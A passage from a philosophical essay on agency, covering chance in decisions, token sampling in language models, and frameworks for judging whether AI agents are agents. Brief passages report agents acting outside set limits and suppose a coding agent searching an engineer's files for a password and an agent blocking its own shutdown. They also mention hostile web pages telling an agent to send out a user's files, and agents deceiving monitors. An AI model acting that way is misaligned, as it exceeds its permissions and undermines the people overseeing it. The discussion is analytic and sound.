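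Potter also considers the idea that a free agent must be able to choose otherwise right up to the moment of decision. He agrees with critics that this ability would be dangerous, since people might suddenly act against everything they had concluded, but he denies that people have it. In his view, a decision is a process in which the whole system gradually settles into a new state. Someone strongly inclined towards one option can still change their mind, but this takes time.

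The simplest projective simulation robot has this dangerous ability. It may have learned that the arrow means "right" and still go left, although nothing it has learned supports that move. The check makes this rarer, but on its last try the robot still has to carry out whatever move comes up.

### Practical reasons to use chance

Exploration is one good reason, unrelated to freedom, to build chance into a model or a machine. A program that always repeats the move that has worked best so far may never detect that another has become better. The invasion robot detects that the symbols have swapped because it occasionally tries the other move. Potter describes a similar process in vertebrates. When an animal's actions are not achieving its goals, the brain can release norepinephrine, a chemical that lets noise shift the cortex out of its usual patterns, so that other options come up. But exploration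 does not always require chance, since a robot programmed to try the other move every twentieth round would also detect the swap.

In competitive games, an agent can do better by being unpredictable. Suppose the attacker no longer shows a symbol and can choose either door. The defender loses 2 points for a break-in at the left door and 1 point for a break-in at the right. If the defender always guards the left door, a clever attacker will always go right, so the defender loses 1 point each time. If the defender instead guards the left door with probability *q*, the average loss is 2(1 − *q*) points when the attacker goes left and *q* points when the attacker goes right. The two losses are equal when *q* is 2/3. The defender then loses only 2/3 of a point on average, whatever the attacker does.

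Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy. It works even if the attacker knows that *q* is 2/3, provided the attacker cannot predict the individual choices. The defender could follow it by rolling a die and guarding the left door on any number from 1 to 4, but we would not say that rolling the die made the defender freer.

Chance can also settle ties. Potter suggests that when people need to act but have no strong reason to prefer one option, noise in the brain may determine which one they choose. This saves time, and they lose little because they don't mind which option they get.

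Psychologists, by contrast, use probabilities because people's behaviour varies. Suppose someone playing two slot machines chooses the one that pays better 80 times out of 100. A model in which people always choose the better machine gives this record a probability of zero. A model in which they choose it with a probability of 0.8 fits the record much better. The remaining 0.2 might reflect real chance in the brain, or it might reflect influences that the psychologist did not measure, such as boredom or a hunch that the other machine was about to pay out. A good fit does not show which explanation is correct.

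### Would pseudo-random numbers do?

A computer running projective simulation usually gets its "random" numbers from a fixed rule. A very small generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and 12, and it goes through all the numbers from 0 to 15 before repeating. Practical generators have much longer cycles. A robot that should go right with probability 3/4 could do so whenever the number was below 12, so with this sequence it would go right six times and then left. Its moves might look random, but someone who knew the rule and the starting number could predict them all.

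Briegel and Müller accept that in most situations an agent using pseudo-random numbers would behave much like one using truly random numbers. The main exceptions are situations in which an opponent might work out the sequence. A predictable generator would be a serious weakness in the game with two doors, as it is in cryptography. Physical devices can avoid this problem by using quantum events, such as whether a single photon passes through a half-silvered mirror or bounces off it.

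The choice of generator creates a difficulty for the claim that indeterminism is a key resource for agency. If God rewound the world, a robot with a pseudo-random number generator would make the same move every time, because the generator would return to its earlier state. The replay argument would then not apply, but the robot would fail Steward's version of the up-to-it condition, because the earlier state of the world would already have settled its move. A robot with a quantum device would have an open future, but the replay argument would apply to it.

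Both robots have the same network, learn by the same rule and check their moves the same way. If these features make the robot an agent, it is an agent whichever source of numbers it uses. If they don't, it is hard to see how a photon could supply what is missing. Briegel and Müller rightly say that the rule inside a pseudo-random generator does not help explain what the agent does, since only the hops and their probabilities matter, but the same is true of the photon's physics.

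As Briegel and Müller acknowledge, someone who thinks agency is compatible with determinism can therefore accept most of their model. Steward's view requires true chance, but true chance only leaves the outcome open, and Steward also requires the agent to settle it.

Quantum physics might also do more than supply random numbers. Briegel and De las Cuevas designed their model so that the random walk could have a quantum version. But Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) argue in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* that agency cannot exist in a purely quantum system, meaning one without decoherence or collapse, which physicists use to explain why measurements have definite results. They require an agent to build a model of the world, use it to compare the likely consequences of different actions, and reliably perform the best one. A conventional program that reads random numbers from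 a quantum device is not a purely quantum system, because each reading gives a definite result. Their argument therefore does not rule out the ordinary version of projective simulation, although a robot that goes to the wrong door one time in twelve may not meet their reliability requirement.

### Chance at many levels

Noble and Noble, like Briegel and Müller, think that constrained chance is essential to agency, but they draw the opposite conclusion about machines. They argue that organisms constrain chance at every level, from the ion channels in a cell's membrane to the way animals anticipate each other's behaviour. In their view, an algorithm cannot replicate this just by including some randomness.

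This is a reasonable description of the invasion robot. Chance affects which link the walk follows and, in some versions, which new clips form. Everywhere else, engineers designed the computer to suppress noise, so that a stored weight of 11 does not drift to 10 because the room is warm. In a living cell, by contrast, molecules constantly jostle at random, and the cell has to function under those conditions.

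However, programs can use chance at more than one level. A programmer could make 1,000 copies of the robot with slightly different forgetting rates, keep the ones that blocked the most attacks, and copy those with small random changes. If the attackers often changed their symbols, robots with higher forgetting rates would probably become more common. Chance would then affect both each robot's moves and the evolution of the population. The programmer could add further levels, such as simulated ion channels that opened and closed at random.

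Noble and Noble could reply that a simulated ion channel is not a real one, but their objection would then be about what the system is made of, or what the chance does for it, and no longer about the number of levels. They do accept that a machine that reproduced the constrained use of chance across scales could become a responsible agent, and they think this would remove the distinction between the living and the artificial.

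Chance at many levels is not enough for agency. The air in a storm moves unpredictably on every scale from molecules to weather systems, and mountains and coastlines constrain its path, but few people would call the storm an agent for that reason. Random processes in an organism often help to keep it alive, as when a B cell happens to produce an antibody that stops an infection. The invasion robot gains nothing comparable from its random moves, since it would last just as long if it let every attacker through.

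## Language models, from chatbots to systems that carry out long tasks

A chatbot picks its words much as the invasion robot picks its moves, by a random draw among options with different weights. It runs on a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, that calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. Engineers have connected such models to tools and a memory, and the resulting systems can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

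### How a chatbot produces text

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary based on the text it is given. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and a separate program, the decoder, picks one token and adds it to the text. The cycle repeats with the longer text until the reply is complete.

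Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a small example. A customer has asked about a refund, and a support program can look up the order, escalate the case to a human, ask for clarification or deny the request. For simplicity, each option is a single token. The model gives them scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of an option with score *z* is

*p* = exp(*z*/*T*) / sum of exp(*z*/*T*) over all the options

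*T* is the temperature, which the operator can set. When it is 1, the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The decoder then draws a number between 0 and 1. Any number below 0.637 selects looking up the order, and any number from there to 0.839 selects escalation, so a draw of 0.7 sends the case to a human. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of looking up the order rises to 0.869, and at 2 it falls to 0.453. The operator can also use greedy decoding, which skips the draw and always takes the most probable token.

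The scores depend on the parameters, which come from training. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains that the parameters start out random, so an untrained model might continue "Elephants don't play" with "purple". The training program compares this with the correct word, "chess", and slightly adjusts all the parameters to reduce the error. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) on about 300 billion tokens of text. Developers usually train a model further by rewarding replies that people rate highly, or chains of reasoning that lead to good answers. On Butlin's account of machine agency, this later training matters more, because only reward makes a model sensitive to what its output is good for.

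### Is the draw a choice?

A chatbot, like a person, can answer a question in several ways, and its past makes some answers more likely than others. The probabilities come from its training and the conversation so far, much as the invasion robot's come from its earlier successes. Briegel and Müller's claim that such probabilities belong to the agent is therefore somewhat plausible for chatbots too.

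But most draws are not what anyone would call decisions. One may determine whether a reply begins with "Sure" or "Certainly", and the next may pick the second half of a long word. The model's parameters also stay fixed while it writes, unlike the robot's weights, which change after every move.

The random numbers usually come from a pseudo-random generator, so the outcome of the draws may already be determined. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that runs two copies of GPT-2, a small model, with the same prompt and the same seed, the number that starts the generator. Under matched conditions, the copies should write exactly the same text.

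The random draws that select a chatbot's tokens are not choices. If they were, the chatbot would stop choosing anything when its operator switched to greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Yet it would still answer the same questions, although its text might become repetitive. Even greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical replies. A server processes many users' requests together, and the batch size can slightly change the rounding in its calculations. If two tokens are almost tied, this can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply may then diverge. A chatbot's answer can therefore vary with how busy the server is, but this variation isn't a form of freedom.

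The whole sequence of tokens is a better candidate for deliberation. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. One run may try algebra and another a numerical example, and later steps can correct earlier ones. This variety comes from sampling the written steps. Hydari and Iqbal stress that a standard network does not itself explore random paths of reasoning, since it performs the same operations each time. The written steps help the model in roughly the way a second try helps the invasion robot, because one bad draw need not determine the final answer.

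### Asking a model to act at random

Sometimes an agent needs to act at random with particular probabilities, like the defender in the game with two doors. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested whether language models can do this. They told three of Google's Gemini models to act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. They repeated the request 1,024 times in independent calls.

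An attacker who knows the patrol's habits will attack the server that it inspects least, so

attacker's success rate = 1 − smallest inspection probability

If a patrol inspects each of the four servers with equal probability, an attacker's best chance of avoiding inspection is 1 − 1/4, or 75%, the lowest any patrol policy can achieve. Against the Gemini models, that chance was between 96.6% and 99.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C about 70% of the time and server B about 30%, which left A and D almost unguarded. Strong models could work out that equal probabilities were best, but they did not patrol that way.

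Other simple requests gave similar results. When asked for a random number, models favoured 7 and 42, and a Qwen model that answered without first reasoning picked only 42 from the numbers 1 to 100. The order of the options also affected the answer. When the list was "left, right, up, down, fire", the preferred answer was "up", but when "up" and "down" came first, it was "left" or "right". Changing the temperature did not solve the problem.

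A language model draws each token at random according to its token probabilities, but training gives it no reliable way to make these match a policy that it has worked out. Matching them is especially difficult when an action takes several tokens, since "move left" and "move right" begin with the same one. A model that reasons at length may also have settled on an answer before it reaches the final draw. Gu and colleagues therefore switched off the reasoning in a small model, Qwen3-8B, and examined its probabilities for the digits 0 to 9. The finished model gave one digit a probability of 66%. The version that had only been through the first stage of training gave no digit more than 14%, which suggests that the later stages make the bias worse.

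Capable models can follow a random policy if someone supplies the random number. Given 0.6394 and a list of seven colours, one model multiplied the number by 7, rounded the result down to 4 and correctly picked purple, item 4 counting from 0. People are also poor at producing random sequences in their heads, so they use coins and dice. Failing to randomise unaided therefore doesn't prove that language models aren't agents. But it weakens any argument that what they do is up to them because their outputs are sampled, since they cannot adjust the randomness to suit what they are doing.

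### How one token can change a task

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and a memory. In each round, the model generates text, and the surrounding software interprets it as an action, such as a database query. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input for the next round.

A draw that would only change the wording of a chatbot's reply can therefore change what an agent does. Suppose Hydari and Iqbal's support agent handles the same refund request twice, with different draws. In one run, it looks up the order, finds that the parcel never arrived and recommends a refund. In the other, it escalates the case, and the customer waits two days for a human to reply. A few tokens in a database query may also determine whether an analysis covers only active accounts or pending ones as well, which affects every later figure.

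These large effects do not turn the draw into a decision. Van Inwagen's replay argument applies to it however much depends on the result.

Mistakes can also accumulate. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a person talking to a chatbot can ignore its wrong answers, whereas an agent working alone may build on them. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance of getting all 50 steps of a task right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. To complete long tasks reliably, an agent must make very few mistakes or correct many of them.

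### Three negative verdicts

*Defining Agency*, which Barandiaran co-wrote, gives individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry as conditions for agency. Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to ChatGPT and conclude that it does not fully meet any of them.

ChatGPT fails the individuality condition because it does not produce or maintain itself. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to identify the system. It could be the text passing through the network, the network's operations, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

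A language model fails the normativity condition because nothing it writes affects whether it continues to exist, and because the standard of error used in its training comes from outside the model. Its text is structured like purposeful writing only because people wrote the training text for their own purposes. Barandiaran and Almendros add that a model can often find a mistake in its answer when a user asks it to look, but otherwise carries on.

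Whether ChatGPT meets the asymmetry condition is harder to decide. It only responds to prompts, but every token it writes becomes part of its next input, so it partly determines what it responds to. Tools and memory increase this effect. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model to something rolling downhill that can partly reshape the slope as it goes.

The conclusions about individuality and normativity follow directly from the definition and would be the same for a far more capable model. The point about unnoticed mistakes is weaker support, because newer models often have planning and self-evaluation built in, as Barandiaran and Almendros report, and a person who overlooks a mistake is still acting. Their argument depends only on the claim that no outcome is good or bad for the model itself, and noticing more mistakes would not change that.

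Barandiaran and Almendros also accept that the verdict on language models depends on one's theory of mind. Many philosophers sympathetic to AI hold that a mind is a system that draws inferences from representations of the world. A language model can infer from a forecast of rain that someone should take an umbrella, so it might well meet the mental condition under this theory. Barandiaran and Almendros think too many things count as agents under such theories, which neglect the difference between an action and any other output.

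Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that algorithms can only imitate agency, even inside a robot. An organism's first goal is to keep producing itself, and nobody gave it that goal, whereas an algorithm always works on someone's behalf, even if its task is as broad as completing text. Organisms also live in what Jaeger calls a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to find out which problems matter. An algorithm's world is small because it consists entirely of instructions and data in a prescribed format.

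The claim about goals is a form of the imposed-goal argument, and the sheepdog is a counterexample unless the argument really depends on self-production. The claim about small worlds has become much less convincing. A language-model agent may now receive a vague request, search websites that nobody prepared for it and meet errors that its designers did not foresee. All of this reaches the agent as tokens, but that does not by itself make its world small, since everything a brain learns about the world reaches it as nerve signals.

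"Imitation" is also an awkward word for some of what these agents do. An actor who pretends to burn a letter still has the letter afterward, but an agent that deletes a file really deletes it. Jaeger could reply that the deletion is real but is not the software's own act. That may be right, but the reason would again have to be that the software does not produce itself.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, also deny that the models of the time were agents, but they leave more room for later ones. They take humans and higher animals as their standard, and deliberately require neither life nor consciousness. In their model, three factors always influence an agent's actions and goals, and the agent's actions change these factors in turn:

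- Its *accessible history* is what it has learned and done as an individual.
- Its *adaptive repertoire* is the set of ways it can interact with its surroundings, and it can add to them.
- Its *external environment* is everything outside it.

An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to get food by cracking things open with a stone may start trying to crack open anything it finds.

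Such an agent is only partly predictable. Someone who knows cats can guess what a cat might do on a table, but they would have to know a particular cat to expect it to push a glass off. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil contrast this with single-celled organisms, whose responses seem to depend on their kind rather than on individual experience. Their model therefore excludes bacteria, which Barandiaran and Almendros treat as a standard example of an agent, but it could include a machine that Barandiaran and Almendros would reject.

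According to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, the language models of 2024 fell short because developers had prepared them for particular kinds of task and closely controlled what they learned from users. Each model was still an example of a type rather than an individual with its own history.

### Adding memory and tools

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil found the missing elements in two experimental systems from 2023. In one, Park and colleagues used ChatGPT to control the characters in a simulated town called Smallville. Each character started with a paragraph about its job, relationships and personality. The program recorded what happened to the character, retrieved relevant memories before each action, and occasionally summarised them in statements such as "I like music". When the researchers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party, she invited nine others, and those who accepted changed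 their plans for the day.

The other system, Coscientist, connected GPT-4 to a web search, technical manuals, a program for running code and real laboratory equipment. It could carry out a chemical reaction from a short request. But it had only these four tools and began each experiment with no memory of the last. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think the Smallville characters can pass as genuine agents within their simulation, although Park and colleagues did not claim this. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also suggest that a system might be an agent in the real world if it had the characters' memory and a version of Coscientist's tools that it could extend.

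Many systems of 2026 come close to this design. Hydari and Iqbal describe agents that combine a language model with stored memories, searchable documents and tools, and mention coding agents that work on real software projects. An agent that can write and run code can make new tools, so its repertoire can grow. The websites and databases it uses are a changing environment. Its history can shape what it does if its operators set it up to keep notes and consult them in later tasks. If it starts afresh each time, it has the same gap as Coscientist.

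These agents can also complete much longer tasks than earlier models could. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Completing long tasks is good evidence that an agent can recover from mistakes, but weaker evidence that it fits van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model, since an agent could work through a very long task and then lose all record of it.

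When a system has a lasting memory, it can be unclear which individual that memory belongs to. Suppose a hospital and a law firm each run a copy of the same model, and each copy keeps a year's worth of notes. By van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's standard, these are plausibly two individuals, because different experiences now shape what they do. Now suppose the hospital replaces the model with a newer one but keeps the notes. The result could be the same agent with a new model or a new agent with the old agent's notes, and nothing in the system seems to determine which. This supports Barandiaran and Almendros's claim that people, not the system, decide where one of these systems begins and ends.

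Storing the memory in external notes is less of a problem. Barandiaran and Almendros compare GPT to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and notes to himself. Leonard plainly acts, even when his notes mislead him, so if a language-model agent does not, the reason must be something other than where it stores its memories.

### Sub-goals that nobody requested

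In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published cases in which their agents acted outside the limits set for them, including break-ins at other organisations during security tests. In such cases an agent may pursue something that no designer or user asked for, which could be read as a sign that it has a goal of its own.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent finds that it needs a password to run the tests. It searches the engineer's files for one, though nobody told it to and the engineer might have forbidden it. But if the agent needs the password only to fix the bug, it will stop looking once someone supplies another way to run the tests. Getting the password is then a sub-goal of the kind Popa described, one that serves a purpose people chose.

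Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would still give new goals some weight. They think such goals make an agent's actions more authentically its own, since they grow out of how this individual pursued its original ones. This is plausible for the capuchin, which may keep cracking things open when there is no food inside. The coding agent would be a closer parallel if it kept collecting passwords after fixing the bug, and did so again in later tasks. Even then, an observer would need to check whether training had rewarded this habit, as the points in CoastRunners rewarded going in circles.

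A sub-goal of staying in operation looks like the best candidate for an intrinsic goal, because the biological condition requires self-maintenance. An agent might, for example, block an attempt to switch it off because it has not finished a report. This resembles an organism avoiding death, but a bacterium finds sugar in order to keep itself going, whereas the agent stays on in order to finish the report. If the user cancelled the report, the agent would have no further reason to stay on, so its goal does not come from self-maintenance.

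Unrequested sub-goals therefore do not meet the biological condition. They are more relevant to the up-to-it condition, at least in a version that does not require indeterminism. The engineer decided that the agent should fix the bug but not how it should do so, and the developers did not foresee this bug or this password. The agent searched for the password because of how it processed the situation. This is a reason to say that the method was partly up to the agent, even though the purpose was not.

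### Generating a policy

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) treats this freedom over methods as the mark of agency in software. An ordinary program executes a policy that somebody wrote in advance. For example, programs that manage groups of computers often compare the computers' actual state with a desired state and apply known corrections. Such a program may run for months without help, but people chose its responses before it started. Automated trading systems and spacecraft with planned responses to emergencies work similarly. A language-model agent, by contrast, receives a goal in ordinary language and generates a new course of action.

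Earlier programs could also produce plans that nobody had written. A chess program works out a new sequence of moves in almost every game, but its designers gave it the rules, which specify exactly what each move does. Foster is describing agents that work without such a model of the task. For example, someone might ask an agent to find out why a website has become slow without telling it which files to read or what each command will do, so the agent has to work out what is relevant as it goes.

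Foster acknowledges that a trained language model is itself a fixed function when it runs. Its parameters do not change, so the whole system, including its memory and random draws, follows one large policy that maps everything it has received to the next token. At this level of description, it executes a policy just as the thermostat does. At a higher level, the model writes a plan during the task, such as "if the database is slow, check the queries first". This plan is a smaller policy, which the model can later replace. Whether the model generates policies or only executes them therefore depends on the level of description, as adaptability did for Floridi and Sanders.

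The distinction is still useful because a system that generates a plan behaves differently when its actions stop working. If a language-model agent controlled the heating when the electrician swapped the heater for a cooler, a capable model could infer the swap from its records and reverse the rule without any change to its parameters. Unlike the frozen cup-game program, it could pass Kenton and colleagues' test within a single task, although it might fail in situations too unlike its training.

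Foster's proposal adds a requirement to the wide notion but doesn't reach the biological condition, because it doesn't matter who set the goal. The proposal comes closer to the up-to-it condition, but it also shows how fragile an agent's control can be. Foster lists redirection by hostile content among the recurring failures of deployed agents. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, and the agent obeys, whoever wrote the page has largely settled what the agent does next. Con artists can manipulate people too, but a person who obeyed every instruction they read would have very little control over their life.

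### The model and its users

All these verdicts concern the model, alone or with its tools, but Van Lier argued in 2023 that the agent is often something larger. ChatGPT writes nothing without a prompt, and little of use unless someone chooses the prompt well, checks the result and asks for corrections, so the user and the model produce the text together. Van Lier borrows the idea of a collaborative agent from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who applied it to automated cars and weapons. Such an agent consists of a human supervisor and a machine that is not autonomous by itself. Because a collaborative agent includes an intelligent human, Van Lier used the idea to reply to Floridi's description of language models as agents without intelligence.

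Barandiaran and Almendros describe software that continually suggests the next words as a person types, based on the person's earlier documents. The writer may accept a suggested sentence as exactly what they meant, even though they had not yet thought of it. Barandiaran and Almendros call this "midtended" agency because the intention forms somewhere between the writer and the machine. The writer can still delete the sentence, but it may be impossible to say which of them came up with the idea.

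The idea is less convincing when the human does very little. A user might type one sentence in the evening and read the finished report in the morning. The user is responsible for the request, just as a manager is responsible for asking an employee to write a report, but nobody concludes that the manager and employee typed the report together. A defender could reply that the employee is already an agent, whereas the model needs the user to make it part of one, but this assumes the point in dispute, that the model is not an agent by itself. Van Lier made the claim only about models current at the time, and it was more accurate for a chatbot in 2023 than it is for a system that works overnight.

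In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle object to looking for agency inside any system, whether or not the system includes the user. They draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and to some things, in particular social settings. Samoan grammar, for instance, can mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", which gives researchers evidence of whom speakers treat as an agent. In a study by Anicker and Flaßhoff, some participants regarded a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others did not. Timaite and Castelle conclude that it makes no sense to say that AI systems have "increasing agency", as though agency were a quantity inside them.

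They are right that measurements such as METR's do not measure agency directly. A model's time horizon could grow from minutes to hours while everyone still regarded it as a tool. But it does not follow that agency is only a matter of attribution. People may disagree about whether a tethered fly is steering or merely twitching, and an experiment that tests whether it learns to avoid heat can help settle the question. If agency were only a matter of attribution, neither side could be wrong about the fly, and the experiment would be irrelevant to their disagreement.

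Timaite and Castelle's practical concern is that companies may call their products agents to avoid blame for what the products do. This is a serious worry, but as in Popa's argument, whether the software acts is a separate question from who is responsible. For example, a dog that bites a postman has acted, but its owner may still be held responsible.

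## One threshold, several kinds, or degrees

The table compares nine of the systems discussed so far. "Disputed" means that people who know the facts disagree, often because they interpret the condition differently. The last column uses Davidson's demanding sense of belief and intention, because in Dennett's sense even a thermostat has beliefs.

| System | Senses and acts | Learns | Maintains itself | Comes from a reproducing lineage | Uses chance in deciding | Has beliefs and intentions |
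|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cup-game program | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| *E. coli* | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Tierra program | Disputed | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Homeostat | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Yes | No |
| Habit robot | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Fruit fly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
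| Invasion robot | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Language-model agent | Yes | Disputed | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |

A Tierra program reads its neighbours' code, which may or may not count as sensing. The homeostat finds a wiring that works but keeps no record of those that failed. The habit robot has self-maintaining habits but does not maintain itself. *E. coli* tumbles in a largely random direction, but a tumble may not be a decision. The fly's turns may be chaotic rather than random. A language-model agent keeps notes while its parameters stay fixed, and most of its random draws have no important effect. Whether it believes what it writes depends on which theory of mind one accepts.

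Both organisms in the table sense their surroundings, maintain themselves and come from a reproducing lineage. These traits occur together because a cell that did not maintain itself would decay before it could divide, and one that did not sense its surroundings would leave fewer descendants. Chai and Railton (2025) similarly argue in *Agency in Humans and AI* that the earliest agents must have been able to get what they needed to survive and reproduce.

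Engineers can build any of these features without the others. Tierra's programs have a lineage but do not maintain themselves, and the invasion robot learns but has no lineage and does not maintain itself. Whether a machine counts as an agent therefore depends on which of these features the word refers to, whereas a biologist who calls a bacterium an agent can often leave that open.

### Intermediate kinds

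Longin keeps both the loose and the strict notions of agency and adds kinds between them. Each kind has stricter criteria than the one below it. Longin believes that all AI systems have the lowest kind, as defined by Barandiaran and colleagues, and that none has the highest, which is Davidson's.

For the middle of the scale, Longin proposes a "minimal theory of mind", an idea from research on young children and other primates. Suppose a father puts his keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and someone moves them to a shelf. A child who doesn't know what a belief is can still predict that he will look in the drawer. The child only has to notice that the father is trying to get the keys, keep track of where he last encountered them, and expect him to act as if they were still there.

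According to Longin, writing in 2020, rule-based programs and learning programs cannot attribute goals to the things they observe unless someone designs them to. Programs with a belief-desire-intention design come closer, because they keep a record of their surroundings and their own goals, but they do not attribute goals to what they observe either. A program that combined this design with learning might do so. The question has since become harder to answer. Chai and Railton report that some studies find a theory of mind in large language models, while others explain the same results by shallow patterns in the data.

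Longin is right that many cases are possible between a thermostat and a person, but predicting what others will do is an odd criterion for agency. A security camera could run software that predicts where people will look for their keys while doing nothing but watch. A solitary animal that never had to predict anyone's behaviour could still search for water and avoid danger. The scale also ranks the kinds of agency in a single order, although a system could meet the biological condition without the mental one, or the reverse.

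### Five dimensions

A single scale is unnecessary if agency varies in several ways at once. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes each system by its position on five dimensions.

In its simplest form, *goal-directedness* means seeking certain states in many different situations and restoring them after a disturbance. Dung adopts Dennett's view that a system has a goal if attributing the goal helps to predict or explain what it does. At a higher level, the system represents how valuable an outcome is and which actions lead to it, and uses both to choose what to do. A system that works by habit stores only the value of the action. Experimenters can tell the difference by making a reward less attractive. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food pellets, and the pellets then make it ill. The rat should press less the next time it sees the lever if it is pursuing the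 pellets, but it will carry on for a while if it is pressing out of habit. The cup-game program works by habit, since it stores a value for each cup and nothing about the coin.

An *autonomous* system must at least start its own behaviour, as animals do and a television does not. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what evolution or a designer built into it.

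*Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help. A chatbot that only gives advice has none, because a person has to act on the advice. Dung gives a low score to a program that acts only in a video game, or under human supervision, and a high score to one that acts directly and successfully on the physical world. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, score very low on efficacy but may score high on everything else.

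*Planning* begins when a system learns to value an outcome for what it leads to later. It increases with how far ahead the system can plan. Inherited behaviour that happens to have later benefits does not count as planning.

*Intentionality* is the ability to act for reasons. Dung proposes that a system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. The beliefs need not be exactly like human ones, but the system must be able to combine them flexibly and adjust them to new evidence.

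Suppose 0 means that a feature is absent, 1 that it is present in a basic form and 2 that it is well developed. These are rough scores for a bacterium and a language-model agent with tools:

| Dimension | *E. coli* | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 1: seeks some conditions and avoids others | 2: can compare the likely results of different actions |
| Autonomy | 1: starts its own behaviour but does not learn | 1: works for hours unprompted, but usually starts on request |
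| Efficacy | 2: swims and feeds without help | 1: acts through tools that people provide and may supervise |
| Planning | 0: has learned no means to later ends | 2: carries out tasks with many dependent steps |
| Intentionality | 0: has no beliefs | Disputed: can state and revise reasons, which may not be its own |

Dung says that one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, neither the bacterium nor the language-model agent has more agency, because the bacterium scores higher on efficacy and the language-model agent scores higher on goal-directedness and planning. But the language-model agent has more agency than a chatbot that runs on the same model without tools. It can do everything the chatbot can, and can also act without a person to carry out its suggestions. This gives a clear meaning to "increasing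 agency", a phrase that Timaite and Castelle consider senseless.

### Is there still a line to draw?

In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) argue that we should stop looking for a single set of criteria that separates agents from everything else. They think philosophers who model agency on adult humans are too quick to deny that software can act, and technologists are too quick to deny that people are special. For example, when critics called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by chance without understanding them, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he and everyone else were stochastic parrots too.

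Symons and Abumusab give the example of software that attends a meeting in someone's place, presents their main points and takes notes. This is convenient for one person, but if everyone does it, meetings as we know them will no longer take place. To anticipate such effects, we need to know what the software can do in social settings, such as whether it responds to social norms. Knowing only whether it is an agent would not help. Symons and Abumusab call some AI systems social agents without assuming that these systems have the abilities or moral standing of adult humans.

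Mitchell, Potter's co-author, takes a similar view of living things. He told Quanta Magazine that agency is not all-or-none, so a fixed list of criteria is unhelpful. Potter said in the same article that the main way to make agency a scientific concept would be to work out how to measure its different dimensions.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil agree with Symons and Abumusab that thresholds based on human beings are too strict, since they exclude most animals. But van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want to keep a threshold, because calling something an agent changes how people treat it. For example, someone whose cat likes pushing things off tables stops leaving mugs there. People rely on machines but do not trust them, because they do not expect a machine to understand why something is wrong or to care about anyone's well-being. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that if language models were agents like us, we could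 give them responsibilities without supervising them, but that if they only resemble agents in some ways, we should keep safeguards and check their work.

Relying on something differs from trusting it, but this difference does not match the one between non-agents and agents. The cat is an agent on van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's own account, yet nobody trusts it with responsibilities. Trust also comes in degrees. Parents may let a 15-year-old look after a younger child for an evening but not for a month, and a bank may require two signatures from employees who are undoubtedly agents. A system that can form new goals may need more safeguards than one that cannot. Chai and Railton warn that AI agents could make plans to stop people from interfering with their work, or could deceive anyone who monitors them.

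A practical need for a threshold doesn't show that a natural one exists. People mature gradually, but many countries let them vote from age 18 because election officials need a rule they can apply. A regulator could set a similar threshold by requiring extra tests for any AI system that can spend money without approval. The regulator would not have to decide whether the system was really an agent.

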